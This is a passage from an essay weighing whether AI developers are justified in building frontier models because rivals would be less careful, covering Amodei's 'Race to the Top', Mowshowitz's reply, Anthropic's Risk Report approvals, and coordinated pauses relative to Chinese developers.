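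If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. Its departure makes the world less safe only if it raises the careless company's risk from 3% to more than 3.97%, an increase of about a third. That could happen if the careful company had been supplying safety methods that the careless one used, pressing it to improve, or building systems that could defend against its mistakes. The departure could also lower the careless company's risk, because with one fewer competitor it would have less reason to hurry.

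Amodei believes that Anthropic's influence is worth its risk. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which the company shows that a safety practice is possible and others copy it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. He admits that this influence is stronger if Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that rivals copy Anthropic's pursuit of more powerful AI as well as its safety practices, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

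An AI developer's example is probably more effective than an oil company's decision to withhold oil, because rivals can copy a safety method cheaply. But the evidence for this is mostly Amodei's own account. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so Anthropic's September call for a slower pace had little visible effect on Google's schedule.

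Every developer can also believe that it is more careful than its rivals. If three companies each say that they have to stay ahead because the other two are less careful, at least two of them are wrong. A company is badly placed to judge whether it is the most careful, particularly when the answer determines whether it may keep selling its best product.

Anthropic's policy offers some protection against wishful thinking. When the company relies heavily on comparisons with rivals, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern it, must both approve the Risk Report. The company must also publish what it knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to encourage regulation. The last requirement resembles Heath's condition on the excuse. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could test the comparison better than any one company can.

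Even if the argument succeeds, a developer may not be entitled to keep the profits. A developer that says it builds dangerous AI only because others would do it worse is in much the same position as George, the chemist in the weapons laboratory. On Rendall's view, it should give up most of what it earns beyond what its next-best permissible business would bring in, and spend the money on reducing the danger. Funding safety research would count towards this, but paying dividends would not.

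Common rules would weaken the argument about rivals. Amodei opposes a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker, he also says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is six months, the American companies could all wait up to six months without a Chinese company passing them, while a company three months ahead of its American rivals could wait only three months on its own. Competition law may forbid the companies to agree on this privately, which gives them a strong reason to ask the government for permission or for a rule. In the meantime, a developer with a three-month lead can use it for safety work without giving up first place.
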